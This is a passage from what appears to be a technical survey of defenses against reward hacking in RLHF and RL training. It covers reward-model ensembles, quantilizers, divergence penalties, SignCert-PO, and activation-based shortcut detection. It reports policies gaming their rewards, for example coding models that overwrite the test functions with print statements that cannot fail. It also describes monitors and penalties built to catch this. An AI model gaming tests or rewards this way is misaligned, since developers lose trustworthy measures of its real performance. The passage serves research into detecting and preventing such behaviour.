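|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4, 5, 6 | 5 | 4 | 4.67 |
| Exploit that fools one model | 12, 3, 3 | 6 | 3 | −3 |
| Exploit that fools all three | 8, 9, 10 | 9 | 8 | 8.67 |

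The mean ranks the first exploit above the good answer, and both pessimistic rules reverse that order. Every rule gives the second exploit the highest reward, because the models' scores for it are as close together as their scores for the good answer.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, showed that all three rules come from one formula:

$$\tilde r = -\beta \log\Big(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} e^{-R_i/\beta}\Big).$$

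The formula gives the lowest average reward an adversary could produce by weighting the models unequally, with a KL penalty of strength $\beta$ added for departing from equal weights. A very large $\beta$ gives the mean, and a $\beta$ near zero gives the lowest reward from any model. If the uncertainty is Gaussian, the formula reduces to the mean minus the variance divided by $2\beta$, so $\lambda = 0.5$ corresponds to $\beta = 1$.

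The Gaussian shortcut can make the estimate far too low. For the exploit that fools one model, the full formula with $\beta = 1$ gives 3.4, while the variance penalty gives −3, which is lower than any model's score. An excellent answer that only one model recognized would also get −3. Variance estimates from small ensembles are also imprecise. Hahami and colleagues put the typical relative error at about 71% for five models, and by the same formula it is 100% for three. They still recommend the variance penalty as a default for small ensembles, but their purely theoretical paper doesn't test it.

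Combining scores also requires the reward models to share a zero point, which preference training doesn't provide. If one model scored every response to a prompt far higher than the others, the minimum would never come from that model. In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevented this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

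### How well ensembles worked

Coste and colleagues used the gold-model design, with a 7-billion-parameter reward model supplying the labels. In some experiments, they reversed 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among annotators. Each ensemble had five small proxies, trained on identical data with different random seeds. The policy was a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model.

The first experiments picked the best of up to 12,500 responses to each prompt. With 44-million-parameter proxies, ensembles raised the final gold score over the average single proxy by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones. Slower learning can't explain these gains, because every method chose from the same number of responses. With noisy labels, the gold score eventually fell under the ensemble mean but not under either pessimistic rule.

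Under PPO, the pessimistic rules reduced overoptimization but did not eliminate it. Adding a KL penalty with a weight of 0.01 prevented it with almost no loss in gold score, while a single reward model needed a weight of 0.2, which lowered the gold score noticeably. Disagreement among the models helps explain the difference. With noisy labels, training on the mean raised the variance of the models' scores to about 2.5 times its starting value, so the policy had moved toward responses that some models overrated. With the variance penalty, the variance rose by only about 20%.

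Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favorable conclusion with real human preferences. They pretrained five T5 language models from scratch at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and fine-tuned each one five times to get 25 reward models per task and size. The models had nearly the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but two models with different pretraining seeds often disagreed about which of 16 responses was best.

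Ensembles of five helped, especially if their members had different pretraining. When the largest of these models chose among candidate summaries, the choice beat a summary from the starting policy in this share of cases, according to a still larger reward model:

| Reward used to choose | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models, same pretraining | 87.3% |
| Five models, different pretraining | 90.0% |

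Those figures use the mean score. Pessimistic rules rarely did better than the mean, and the worst-case rule was worse overall.

Reinforcement learning then exposed the errors that all members of an ensemble shared. In the human preference data for a helpful assistant, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses were lists. After training against an ensemble, roughly half of the policy's responses were lists. On one summarization task, the summaries doubled in length. On another, where the reward measured factual consistency, they became shorter and left out more numbers. Training against single members of the ensembles produced similar changes.

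Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well for borderline cases but underestimate it far from the training data, where all the models can extrapolate in the same wrong direction. The gold-model experiments were less likely to reveal this problem because they treated the gold model's scores as true quality, including any bias toward lists.

### One model instead of several

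An ensemble multiplies the compute needed for scoring, because every model has to read every response. *UMM-RM* (2025) describes ensembles that need less compute and share most of their parameters. It cites a comparison in which ensembles of small add-on modules (LoRA adapters) resisted reward hacking better than ensembles of output layers on one shared network.

In *WARM*, Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned several reward models from a shared pretrained model, with different settings and data orders, and then averaged their parameters to make a single model. The merged model takes no more compute to run than one of the original models. WARM isn't strictly pessimistic, because the merged model gives no estimate of uncertainty, but averaging removes some errors that only a few of the models make.

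A simplified linear analysis in the WARM paper shows why. If a fraction $p$ of training runs learns to rely on some feature of the text, then with many models, averaging the scores gives that feature a weight proportional to $p$, while averaging the parameters gives it a weight proportional to $p^2$. A quirk that 20% of runs learn has a weight of 0.2 under score averaging and 0.04 under parameter averaging. A preference for long answers that every run learns keeps a weight of 1 either way, so we shouldn't expect WARM to remove the errors that Eisenstein and colleagues found in whole ensembles.

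On summarization, a policy trained with WARM beat one trained with a single reward model in 79.4% of comparisons, as judged by the same PaLM model that had labeled the training preferences. A separate, larger reward model also gave WARM higher scores at equal KL divergence, which is stronger evidence that WARM does more than slow learning. Merging ten models delayed the collapse longer than merging six but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect that the four extra models were less accurate.

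Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimated uncertainty from a single reward model. Their method, AdvPO, uses the model's last-layer embedding $e(x,y)$, the list of numbers from which the model computes its score. The uncertainty is

$$u(x,y) = b\sqrt{e(x,y)^\top M^{-1} e(x,y)}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i e_i e_i^\top,$$

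where the sum covers the responses in the preference data, $b$ scales the confidence interval and $\lambda$ keeps $M$ invertible. Suppose $\lambda = 1$ and 1,000 training responses all have the embedding $(1, 0)$. Another response with that embedding has an uncertainty of about $0.03b$, but a response at $(0, 1)$, a direction missing from the data, has an uncertainty of $b$. The theory behind the formula assumes an infinitely wide network. In experiments with a gold model, this uncertainty did rise as the gap between proxy and gold scores widened. On summaries it tracked the gap better than an ensemble of three smaller models.

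AdvPO also penalizes responses as a group rather than separately, based on the plausible reward-model error that would most overrate the policy's responses overall. If two responses have the embeddings $(0, 1)$ and $(0, -1)$, separate penalties would subtract $b$ from each reward. But in this linear model, an error that overrates one must underrate the other, so AdvPO applies no penalty to the pair. To limit pessimism further, it measures the policy's reward relative to that of reference answers.

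The table shows how often AdvPO's answers won, tied and lost in comparisons judged by GPT-4 and human labelers.

| Opponent | Dialogue: win / tie / loss | Summaries: win / tie / loss |
|---|---|---|
| PPO | 31% / 49% / 20% | 75% / 7% / 18% |
| PPO with reference answers | 35.5% / 39.5% / 25% | 55% / 6% / 39% |
| Three models, variance penalty | 43% / 26.5% / 30.5% | 77% / 3% / 20% |
| AdvPO without reference answers | 36.5% / 33% / 30.5% | 74% / 9% / 17% |

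Much of AdvPO's large lead over PPO on summaries came from using reference answers. The lead shrank from 57 points to 16 against a version of PPO that also used them, so 16 points is the better measure of what pessimism contributed.

### Two tests from 2026

Singha (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking*, divides an action's estimated value by a measure of uncertainty:

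$$J(s,a) = \frac{\mu(s,a)}{1 + \lambda\big(\alpha\,\sigma_m(s,a) + \beta\,\sigma_h(s,a)\big)}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the mean of five value estimates, $\sigma_m$ is their standard deviation, and $\sigma_h$ is the standard deviation of rewards from three simulated annotators. With the settings in the experiments, the denominator is $1 + \sigma_m + \sigma_h$. If both standard deviations are 1, a $\mu$ of 12 becomes a score of 4, but a $\mu$ of −12 becomes −4, so uncertainty raises the score of a bad action. Singha's guarantee that uncertainty lowers the score applies only when $\mu$ is positive.

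The main test used a grid in which reaching the goal added 10 points and each step subtracted 0.1. Trap squares gave 4 points, although the true objective penalized them. The table covers the last 100 training episodes on a 10-by-10 grid with three traps.

| Method | Mean reward per episode | Trap visits |
|---|---|---|
| DQN | 165.87 | 4,289.5 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 169.03 | 4,366.6 |
| Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting | 1.23 | 274.0 |

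Trap visits fell by 93.6%. Most of the lost reward was false reward from the traps, as Singha intended, but the agent seems to have lost some legitimate reward too. Reaching the goal on the last of the 80 permitted steps would earn about 2 points, so an average of 1.23 means that the agent sometimes failed to reach it. On a 6-by-6 grid, its true return was −4.0, which was much better than ordinary Q-learning's −19.8 but poor for a task with a 10-point goal.

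Conservative Q-learning didn't help, as expected when the agent has data from thousands of visits to the traps.

The test also made the traps easy to detect. One simulated annotator's ratings were five times as noisy at the traps as elsewhere, so disagreement among the annotators partly revealed where the traps were. When Singha removed the annotators and kept only the disagreement among value estimates, trap visits on the small grid still fell from 16.2 to 4. Some of the reported figures appear inconsistent. Another table lists only 141 and 10 trap visits for the 10-by-10 grid. Singha also gives the gap between observed and true return on the small grid as 3.2, but the listed returns of 9.1 and −4.0 differ by 13.1.

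Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) argue in *Pessimism's Paradox* that more cautious training can make later reward hacking worse. They trained three copies of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns from preference pairs without a separate reward model. The copies differed in how strongly training held them to the starting model. They then optimized each copy against three reward models while tracking its accuracy on school math problems. Their measure of hacking damage was 31.1 for the least constrained copy, 43.0 for the next and 145.8 for the most constrained.

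This is weak evidence, because three results would fall in that order by chance one time in six. The gap between proxy and true reward was negative for most of training, so the measure, which counts only positive stretches, ignored most of the run. The more cautious models barely showed the loss of variety proposed as the cause, since all three models began the second stage with nearly the same entropy. The second stage also used the mean of the three reward models, so the experiment didn't test a pessimistic reward.

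### Quantilizers: a limit on the top responses

Uncertainty estimates fail when every model makes the same mistake. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, proposed a safeguard that needs no such estimate. It starts from a trusted distribution $\pi_0$, such as the responses of the model before reinforcement learning. A quantilizer ranks those responses by proxy reward and samples from the top fraction $q$ in proportion to their original probabilities:

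$$\pi_q(y) = \begin{cases} \pi_0(y)/q & \text{if } y \text{ is in the top fraction } q, \\ 0 & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

No response can become more than $1/q$ times as likely as it originally was. If $q$ is 1%, an exploit that originally had a probability of 0.00001 can reach at most 0.001, however high it scores.

Taylor's argument works without knowing which responses are exploits. Let $c(y)$ be any harm that a response does, with $c(y) \ge 0$. Then

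$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_q}[c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\pi_0}[c].$$

A 1% quantilizer's expected harm is at most 100 times that of the trusted distribution, so the quantilizer is acceptable if that much harm is acceptable. Taylor also proved that no other policy achieves a higher expected proxy reward while keeping this guarantee for every possible kind of harm.

The limit holds only if the reference stays fixed. If a developer used the updated policy as the reference in each new round, as PPO's clip does, a 1% quantilizer could raise the exploit's probability from 0.00001 to 0.001 in the first round and 0.1 in the second, and the exploit could account for every response in the third. The reference must also contain few exploits. If 1% of its responses are exploits and they score highest, a 1% quantilizer produces only exploits.

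In *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) applied the idea to agents that see false rewards in some states. They proved that without a limit on the corruption, no policy can reduce the worst-case loss by more than half. If only a few states are corrupted, choosing at random among the high-reward states helps.

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1, at most a fraction $\varepsilon$ of states show a false reward, and at least a fraction $1-\delta$ of states show a reward of $\delta$ or more. An agent that picks one of these high-reward states at random lands in a corrupted one with probability at most $\varepsilon/(1-\delta)$. Its expected true reward is therefore at least

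$$\delta\left(1 - \frac{\varepsilon}{1-\delta}\right),$$

which equals $(1-\sqrt\varepsilon)^2$ when $\delta = 1-\sqrt\varepsilon$. If 1% of states are corrupted, the agent picks among states that show at least 0.9 and can expect at least 0.81. An agent that goes straight to the highest reward could end up in a corrupted state worth 0.

This guarantee, unlike the one for Filtered Policy Gradient, still holds when the policy learns to repeat an exploit, because the fraction of corrupted *states* does not depend on how often the agent visits them.

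### Chi-squared penalties

A quantilizer imposes a hard limit on how much more likely a response can become. A chi-squared penalty discourages the same growth gradually. It charges the policy for

$$\chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_0}\left[\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)^2\right].$$

The next table compares this with KL divergence for an exploit that starts at 0.00001, while all other responses keep their relative probabilities.

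| Exploit's new probability | KL divergence | Chi-squared divergence |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.004 | 0.1 |
| 1% | 0.06 | 10 |
| 10% | 0.83 | 1,000 |
| 50% | 5.1 | 25,000 |

KL divergence stays small while the exploit becomes a thousand times as common. The policy in the earlier heavy-tailed example had a KL divergence of 0.02, but its chi-squared divergence would be about a million.

The penalty is a form of pessimism because chi-squared divergence limits how far the reward model can mislead the policy. If the model's root-mean-square error on responses from $\pi_0$ is $s$, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

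$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\hat r - r^*]\big| \le s\sqrt{1 + \chi^2(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)}.$$

A 1% quantilizer has a chi-squared divergence of at most 99, so the estimate of its average reward is off by at most $10s$. This bound holds even if every model in an ensemble makes the same mistake, as long as $s$ measures error against true quality.

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, added such a penalty to DPO by replacing the logarithm of the ratio $\pi/\pi_0$ in its loss with the ratio plus its logarithm. Like Jin, Yang and Wang's guarantee, theirs requires the preference data to cover a good policy but not every possible one. On a summarization task, the method held up better than DPO when training ran longer or the penalty was weaker.

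Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, started from the correlation $\kappa$ between proxy and true reward under the reference policy. Measure the gain in each reward in units of its standard deviation under that policy. Then

$$\text{true gain} \ge \frac{1}{\kappa}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-\kappa^2)\,\chi^2}\right).$$

If the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of 0.9, a proxy gain of 0.8 at a chi-squared divergence of 1 guarantees a true gain of at least 0.40. If the policy needed a divergence of 4 to achieve the same proxy gain, the bound would be −0.08, so the true reward could have fallen. For agents that make sequences of decisions, the divergence compares how often each policy visits a state and takes an action there. Penalizing this divergence prevented reward hacking better than the usual KL penalty in four settings: traffic control, pandemic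 response, insulin dosing and language-model training.

The cost falls on rare good answers. If the penalty is $\beta/2$ times the chi-squared divergence, the optimal policy replaces the KL penalty's exponential factor, $e^{r/\beta}$, with a linear one:

$$\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} = \max\left(0,\ \frac{r(y) - c}{\beta}\right),$$

where $c$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Take $\beta = 1$ and a case where $c = 0$. A response that scores 20 gains four times as much as one that scores 5, compared with about 3.3 million times under the KL penalty. If it started at one in 100,000, it would now appear once in 5,000 responses, whether it was an exploit or the only correct solution.

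## Downweighting by evidence other than the score

An exploit and an excellent answer can get the same score, so telling them apart takes other evidence, such as the features a reward model computes, the policy's internal activations or the verdict of a separate monitor. Masking truncated responses was a simple case of this, because it used the length limit rather than the score to decide which responses to drop.

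*IR³* (Beigi, Jin et al., 2026) reconstructs the reward that a trained model appears to optimize, splits it into separate features and looks for features that are unusually active in known exploits. These features separated exploits from other responses better than a threshold on the proxy reward did, scoring 0.86 to 0.91 compared with 0.58 to 0.79, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But the method needs a small set of known exploits to start from, so it may miss a kind that nobody has noticed.

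### How easily an advantage changes sign

Ono and colleagues assume that reward hacking often comes from advantages with the wrong sign, which make bad responses more likely. Their method, Sign-Certified Policy Optimization (SignCert-PO), measures how much the reward model would have to change to reverse each advantage's sign.

A typical reward model turns a response into a list of features $h$ and computes the score as $w^\top h + b$, where $w$ holds the weight of each feature. Subtracting the group's mean score removes $b$ and leaves

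$$A_j = w^\top (h_j - \bar h),$$

where $\bar h$ is the group's average feature list. Changing the weights by $\delta$ changes the advantage by $\delta^\top(h_j - \bar h)$. For a positive advantage, the most damaging change of length $\epsilon$ points directly against $h_j - \bar h$ and lowers the advantage by $\epsilon \lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert$. The sign flips once this equals the advantage itself, so the smallest change that can flip it is

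$$\Delta_j = \frac{|A_j|}{\lVert h_j - \bar h \rVert}.$$

Ono and colleagues call $\Delta_j$ the certified sign-preservation radius. SignCert-PO then replaces each advantage with its worst case over all changes of length up to $\epsilon$, which amounts to multiplying it by

$$\rho_j = 1 - \frac{\epsilon}{\Delta_j}.$$

The table shows four invented responses with $\epsilon = 0.5$.

| Response | Advantage | Feature distance | Radius | Weight | New advantage |
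|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer with ordinary features | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| Equal advantage, unusual features | 2 | 5 | 0.4 | −0.25 | −0.5 |
| High-scoring exploit, unusual features | 8 | 5 | 1.6 | 0.69 | 5.5 |
| Answer barely above average | 0.2 | 1 | 0.2 | −1.5 | −0.3 |

At a given feature distance, SignCert-PO gives more weight to a response with a larger advantage. It downweights responses most when their features are unusual and their advantage is small, so the exploit with an advantage of 8 keeps more than two thirds of that advantage.

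By the formula for the advantage, the radius equals $\lVert w \rVert\,|\cos\theta|$, where $\theta$ is the angle between $w$ and $h_j - \bar h$. The response's distance from the group mean cancels out, so for a given $w$ the radius depends only on the direction of $h_j - \bar h$. An exploit that moves straight along $w$, the direction in which the reward increases fastest, gets the largest possible radius.

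In a small demonstration by Ono and colleagues, the proxy gave a weight of 1 to the features that legitimate actions used but only 0.4 to the exploits' features, so an exploit had to move 2.5 times as far to earn the same reward. The exploits had the largest advantages but small radii, and SignCert-PO suppressed them. If the proxy had also given the exploits' features a weight of 1, the radius would have been much less useful for identifying them.

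In practice, $\epsilon$ is a chosen quantile of the radii in the batch. At a quantile of 0.4, 40% of responses get a negative weight, so the update pushes them in the direction opposite to their original advantage. This produces an odd jump where the advantage crosses zero. With $\epsilon = 0.5$ and a feature distance of 1, an advantage of 0.01 becomes −0.49, while an advantage of −0.01 becomes 0.49.

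### SignCert-PO's results

The main experiments used a gold model to measure true quality. The table gives each policy's win rate against reference answers after training, in percent. UWO is the variance-penalized ensemble, here with three reward models, and BSPO discourages responses the original policy would rarely produce. Some entries come from a single run and others are averages of three.

| Task and model | Before training | Dr.GRPO | UWO | BSPO | AdvPO | SignCert-PO |
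|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 15.7 | 21.0 | 6.1 | 40.4 | 47.0 | 60.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 27.3 | 66.9 | 59.6 | 78.3 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 25.2 | 63.6 | 38.1 | 50.0 | 69.1 | 72.0 |
| Summaries, Qwen2.5 3B | 35.6 | 89.9 | 81.8 | 63.1 | 90.0 | 91.2 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 1.5B | 37.8 | 26.9 | 38.3 | 31.3 | 36.0 | 48.6 |
| Instructions, Qwen2.5 3B | 47.9 | 42.3 | 46.9 | 43.8 | 48.6 | 50.8 |

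SignCert-PO had the highest win rate in five of the six settings, but its lead was clear only on summaries with Pythia 1B and instructions with Qwen2.5 1.5B. The other three leads were small compared with the variation between runs. On summaries with Qwen2.5 1.5B, it lost to BSPO by 12 points and didn't beat Dr.GRPO. Plain training had already more than doubled the win rate there, which left less hacking to prevent. The downweighting had no visible benefit in that setting, and raising the quantile from 0.1 to 0.5 lowered SignCert-PO's win rate from 66.0% to 53.6%.

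The Pythia 1B result also holds with a different judge, Gemma-3-27B, which is from a different model family than the policies and reward models. With that judge, SignCert-PO scored 43.7%, AdvPO 25.1% and Dr.GRPO 13.3%. SignCert-PO added almost no training time and, unlike AdvPO, doesn't need the reward model's training data.

On Pythia 1B, Dr.GRPO peaked at 55.8% during training before falling to 21.0%, while SignCert-PO peaked at 62.1% and finished at 60.0%. Stopping Dr.GRPO at its peak would therefore recover almost nine tenths of the 39-point gap in final scores. SignCert-PO's remaining lead of 4 to 6 points is evidence that it does more than delay the decline. It also doesn't require developers to identify the right moment to stop.

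However, choosing the quantile requires similar knowledge. On Pythia 1B, the final win rate was 60.0% at a quantile of 0.4 but 20.3% at 0.1, which was no better than Dr.GRPO. Ono and colleagues picked the settings for every method by win rate on the evaluation prompts, as judged by the gold model. A developer without a gold model would need another way to choose them.

SignCert-PO's performance also depends on the strength of the KL penalty. At 0.001, the gold reward collapsed under both SignCert-PO and Dr.GRPO. At 0.005 and 0.01, SignCert-PO did better. A separate test varied the amount of preference data used to train the reward model. With 2.3 million pairs, where Ono and colleagues observed overfitting, Dr.GRPO reached 64.1% and SignCert-PO reached 43.0% to 56.1%, depending on the quantile.

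Retraining the reward model on the policy's new responses worked almost as well as reweighting. It raised Dr.GRPO to 57.6% in one run, and the two methods together reached 62.3%.

### Small advantages got the lowest weights

Ono and colleagues expected responses to have small radii if they had either small advantages or unusual features, such as template-like phrasing or wordiness. When they sorted responses by weight, advantage size varied strongly from the lowest weights to the highest, but feature distance varied much less. The method had mostly downweighted responses whose reward model scores were close to the group's average.

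A version that ignored feature distance reached 54.3% on Pythia 1B, compared with 60.0% for the full method and 21.0% for Dr.GRPO. Most of the improvement therefore needed no information beyond the advantage, although the features appear to have added a few points.

This simpler version subtracts the same amount from the size of every advantage. With a subtraction of 0.5, advantages of 1 and 8 become 0.5 and 7.5, so the larger goes from 8 times the smaller to 15 times. This does the opposite of downweighting unusually high advantages, yet it still prevented most of the decline. Policy filtration also got better results by relying on extreme scores. In both cases the reward came from a learned model, whose errors near the middle of the range may have mattered more than a few inflated scores at the top.

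The method can't help much when the top score is wrong but the features look ordinary. It also requires a reward model with a linear final layer, so it doesn't apply to a test suite that returns pass or fail.

### Outliers behind an information bottleneck

Feature distance might be more useful if the features contained less irrelevant detail. Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, built a reward model, InfoRM, that compresses each response into a short vector $s$ before scoring it. Training maximizes

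$$\log \sigma\big(g(s_w) - g(s_l)\big) - \beta \sum_{y \in \{y_w,\, y_l\}} \mathrm{KL}\big[p(s \mid x, y)\,\|\,N(0, I)\big],$$

where $g$ turns the vector into a score and $N(0,I)$ is a standard Gaussian distribution. The first term rewards correct predictions of human preferences. The second charges the model for information it keeps about the response, so a detail survives only if it improves those predictions enough to cover its cost. A habit such as preferring long answers can still survive if the annotators themselves tended to choose them.

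Miao and colleagues then compared each response with those of the model before reinforcement learning, using the Mahalanobis distance

$$D(s) = \sqrt{(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)}.$$

Here $\mu$ and $\Sigma$ are the mean and covariance of the original responses' vectors. The formula measures each deviation relative to how much the original responses vary in that direction. If their standard deviation is 1 in one direction and 0.1 in another, a deviation of 0.5 counts as 0.5 in the first direction and 5 in the second.

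Across four language models, responses that GPT-4 labeled as reward hacking were much farther from the original responses than other trained responses were. GPT-4 looked for known patterns such as excessive caution, irrelevance and repetition, so the result mostly concerns exploits people had already described.

How well outliers identified hacked responses depended on both the distance measure and the reward model. On Llama2-7B, Euclidean and cosine distance didn't clearly separate the hacked responses, even in InfoRM's compressed space. In a standard reward model, the outliers were more scattered and didn't reliably correspond to hacking. SignCert-PO uses Euclidean distance in a standard reward model, which may be why feature distance contributed so little there.

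Miao and colleagues discourage outliers by subtracting a penalty, $\gamma D(s)$, from the reward, where $\gamma$ sets the penalty's strength. The table gives the percentages of wins, ties and losses for Llama2-7B in GPT-4's comparisons.

| Comparison | Helpfulness prompts | Harmlessness prompts |
|---|---|---|
| InfoRM against a standard reward model | 58.5 / 27.6 / 13.9 | 63.6 / 28.8 / 7.6 |
| InfoRM against a standard reward model with a KL penalty | 64.4 / 25.7 / 9.9 | 34.9 / 36.7 / 28.4 |
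| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM alone | 28.2 / 47.6 / 24.2 | 39.2 / 44.5 / 16.3 |
| InfoRM with the distance penalty against InfoRM with a KL penalty | 57.0 / 30.0 / 13.0 | 30.0 / 45.8 / 24.2 |

The new reward model produced most of the gain on helpfulness. The distance penalty added a net 4 points to helpfulness and 23 to harmlessness, where InfoRM alone still showed some hacking. The distance penalty beat a KL penalty by a large margin on helpfulness and a small one on harmlessness, which suggests that it leaves the policy more room to improve while restraining exploits about as well.

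A developer can also use this distance as an alarm. If the original vectors are roughly Gaussian, $D^2$ follows a known distribution, so the developer can flag every response with a distance that fewer than 1% of original responses would exceed. In the experiments, the share of flagged responses stayed low early in training and rose sharply when outliers appeared. The alarm is less informative for a policy trained with the distance penalty, because that policy has learned to keep the distance small.

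As with any fixed reference, exploits remain outliers even once they are common, and so do legitimate new styles.

### A shortcut direction in the policy's activations

When the reward comes from pass/fail tests, there may be no reward model to inspect, but the policy's own activations are available. Wu and Tang (2026), in *From Rebound to Remedy*, trained small models on LeetCode programming problems and let them overwrite the function that ran the tests. A program that compiled earned 0.5 points, and passing every test earned another 3. The prompts didn't ask the models to hack.

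To detect hacking from activations, Wu and Tang wrote 80 pairs of sentences unrelated to programming. In one pair, the first sentence describes closing support tickets without fixing anything because the metric counts closures, and the second describes fixing the problem. They averaged the difference in activations over 60 of the pairs to get a "shortcut direction", which ordered all 20 remaining pairs correctly. On programming rollouts, it separated hacks from other attempts with a score of 0.97, where 0.5 is chance. Directions for wordiness, formality and code style scored 0.51 to 0.57.

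Their defense, Advantage Modification, projects each rollout's activations onto this direction and standardizes the results within the group to get $z_i$. If $z_i$ is positive, the stronger of two versions changes the reward to

$$r_i' = r_i\,\big(1 - \alpha\,\sigma(z_i)\big).$$

Rollouts at or below the group's average keep their full reward. (Wu and Tang's description takes the activations from the prompt's last token, but that token is the same for the whole group and would make every $z_i$ zero. The results only make sense if the score depends on the response.)

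At the recommended $\alpha = 2$, the multiplier is negative for every positive $z$, because $\sigma(z)$ exceeds one half, so a successful exploit is penalized. At $\alpha = 1$, the exploit would keep up to half its reward. When Wu and Tang raised $\alpha$ from 1 to 2, the hack rate on Phi-4-mini fell from 84.0% to 24.9%, which suggests that exploits need a penalty and not just a smaller reward.

### Why the penalty comes before normalization

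Suppose seven rollouts in a group of eight overwrite the tests and earn 3.5 points each. The eighth is an honest attempt that compiles but fails, and earns 0.5. If the exploits all have the same shortcut score and the honest attempt has a lower one, each exploit has a $z$ of 0.38 and a multiplier of −0.19. The table shows what happens when the algorithm applies the multiplier either to the reward before GRPO's normalization or to the finished advantage.

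| Rollout | No penalty | Multiplier applied after normalization | Multiplier applied before normalization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each exploit | 0.38 | −0.07 | −0.38 |
| Honest failure | −2.65 | −2.65 | 2.65 |

Applying the multiplier after advantages are calculated stops training from reinforcing the exploits but still leaves the honest attempt with a large negative advantage. Applying it before they are calculated lowers each exploit's reward to −0.65, which lowers the group's mean and makes the honest attempt the best of the eight. The defense can therefore work even when most attempts are exploits, as long as the group contains a better attempt.

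The weaker version subtracts $\alpha z_i$ from the reward. In this group, it would leave each exploit with 2.74 points, well above the honest attempt's 0.5, and GRPO's normalization would restore the original advantages exactly. By the same calculation, subtraction puts exploits below honest failures only when exploits make up less than about 31% of the group. This may explain why it performed much worse in training. Wu and Tang offer a different explanation, that the multiplier concentrates the penalty on high-reward rollouts, whereas subtraction also penalizes legitimate ones.

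### What Advantage Modification achieved

In the next table, the hack rate comes from test problems where the model could overwrite the tests. The LeetCode and HumanEval columns show the percentage of problems solved without that access. Generation-time suppression removes the shortcut direction from the activations while the model writes. The judge, Claude 4.5 Haiku, penalized rollouts that appeared to exploit the evaluator.

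| Training | Phi-4-mini: hack rate | LeetCode | HumanEval | Llama-3.2-3B: hack rate | LeetCode | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With access, no defense | 99.9 | 1.2 | 57.3 | 78.9 | 1.9 | 43.2 |
| With access, generation-time suppression | 72.3 | 6.1 | 60.9 | 53.4 | 3.0 | 44.5 |
| With access, judge penalty | 31.6 | 8.1 | 61.2 | 23.6 | 4.3 | 45.1 |
| With access, subtraction | 64.8 | 4.2 | 58.9 | 47.8 | 3.0 | 43.2 |
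| With access, multiplier | 24.9 | 12.0 | 65.2 | 15.1 | 5.1 | 47.6 |
| Without access, no defense | 2.5 | 15.2 | 68.2 | 1.9 | 6.8 | 48.7 |
| Without access, multiplier | 2.7 | 15.0 | 67.8 | 1.8 | 6.8 | 50.6 |

The multiplier cut hacking by about three quarters or more and recovered much of the lost programming ability. On Qwen3-4B, it lowered the hack rate from 79.0% to 18.1% and raised the LeetCode score from 11.5% to 20.1%. On the two smaller models, the judge's penalty achieved most of that reduction in hacking without using any activations. The results tables don't include the untrained models, so some of the preserved ability could come from the policy changing less.

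The last two rows measure the harm to legitimate learning when models can't overwrite the tests. It was close to zero, which is surprising given the formula. Even in a group without exploits, some correct programs have above-average shortcut scores. A correct program with a $z$ of 0.5 would get −0.86 points, less than the 0.5 for a program that compiles but fails. Perhaps the correct programs that lose their reward differ little from those that keep it, so the policy still learns to write correct programs from the rest. However, both models solved few LeetCode problems, so this experiment provides little evidence about a policy that depends on one rare correct answer.

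### Capping correct rollouts brought hacking forward

Hacking in Wu and Tang's experiments came in three phases, and the pattern repeated over five runs of each model. For about the first ten steps, the models often rewrote the tests, but their own programs couldn't pass the new ones. For roughly the next 15 steps, they mostly tried to solve the problems. Then they went back to rewriting the tests, this time replacing the checks with print statements that could never fail.

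Wu and Tang suspected that the models went back to hacking because legitimate attempts earned too little reward. They first switched to easier problems. Phi-4-mini then kept solving them legitimately, but Llama-3.2-3B, which solved fewer, still returned to hacking.

In the second, more direct test, Wu and Tang limited how many *correct* rollouts, out of 256 per training step, could contribute to the update. They tried caps of 50, 40, 30, 20 and 10. The lower the cap, the sooner both models began hacking successfully.

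Any defense that damps high advantages without identifying which ones come from exploits can also damp correct solutions to hard problems. These solutions compete with exploits for probability under the policy, so removing them from the update makes it easier for an exploit to dominate the policy's outputs. A filter that discarded most rare correct answers and missed some exploits could cause more hacking than no filter.

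### Penalties and screening with imperfect monitors

A benchmark released in December 2025 used almost the same exploit to compare ways developers can respond when a monitor flags a rollout. Before training, Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of responses. After 200 training steps without a defense, it hacked about 79% of the test problems that allowed it.

The researchers tried two responses when a monitor flagged a rollout. The *penalty* subtracted as much reward as a correct answer earned. *Screening* removed the rollout from the update, which is equivalent to giving it a weight of zero. They trained three models for each combination of monitor and response.

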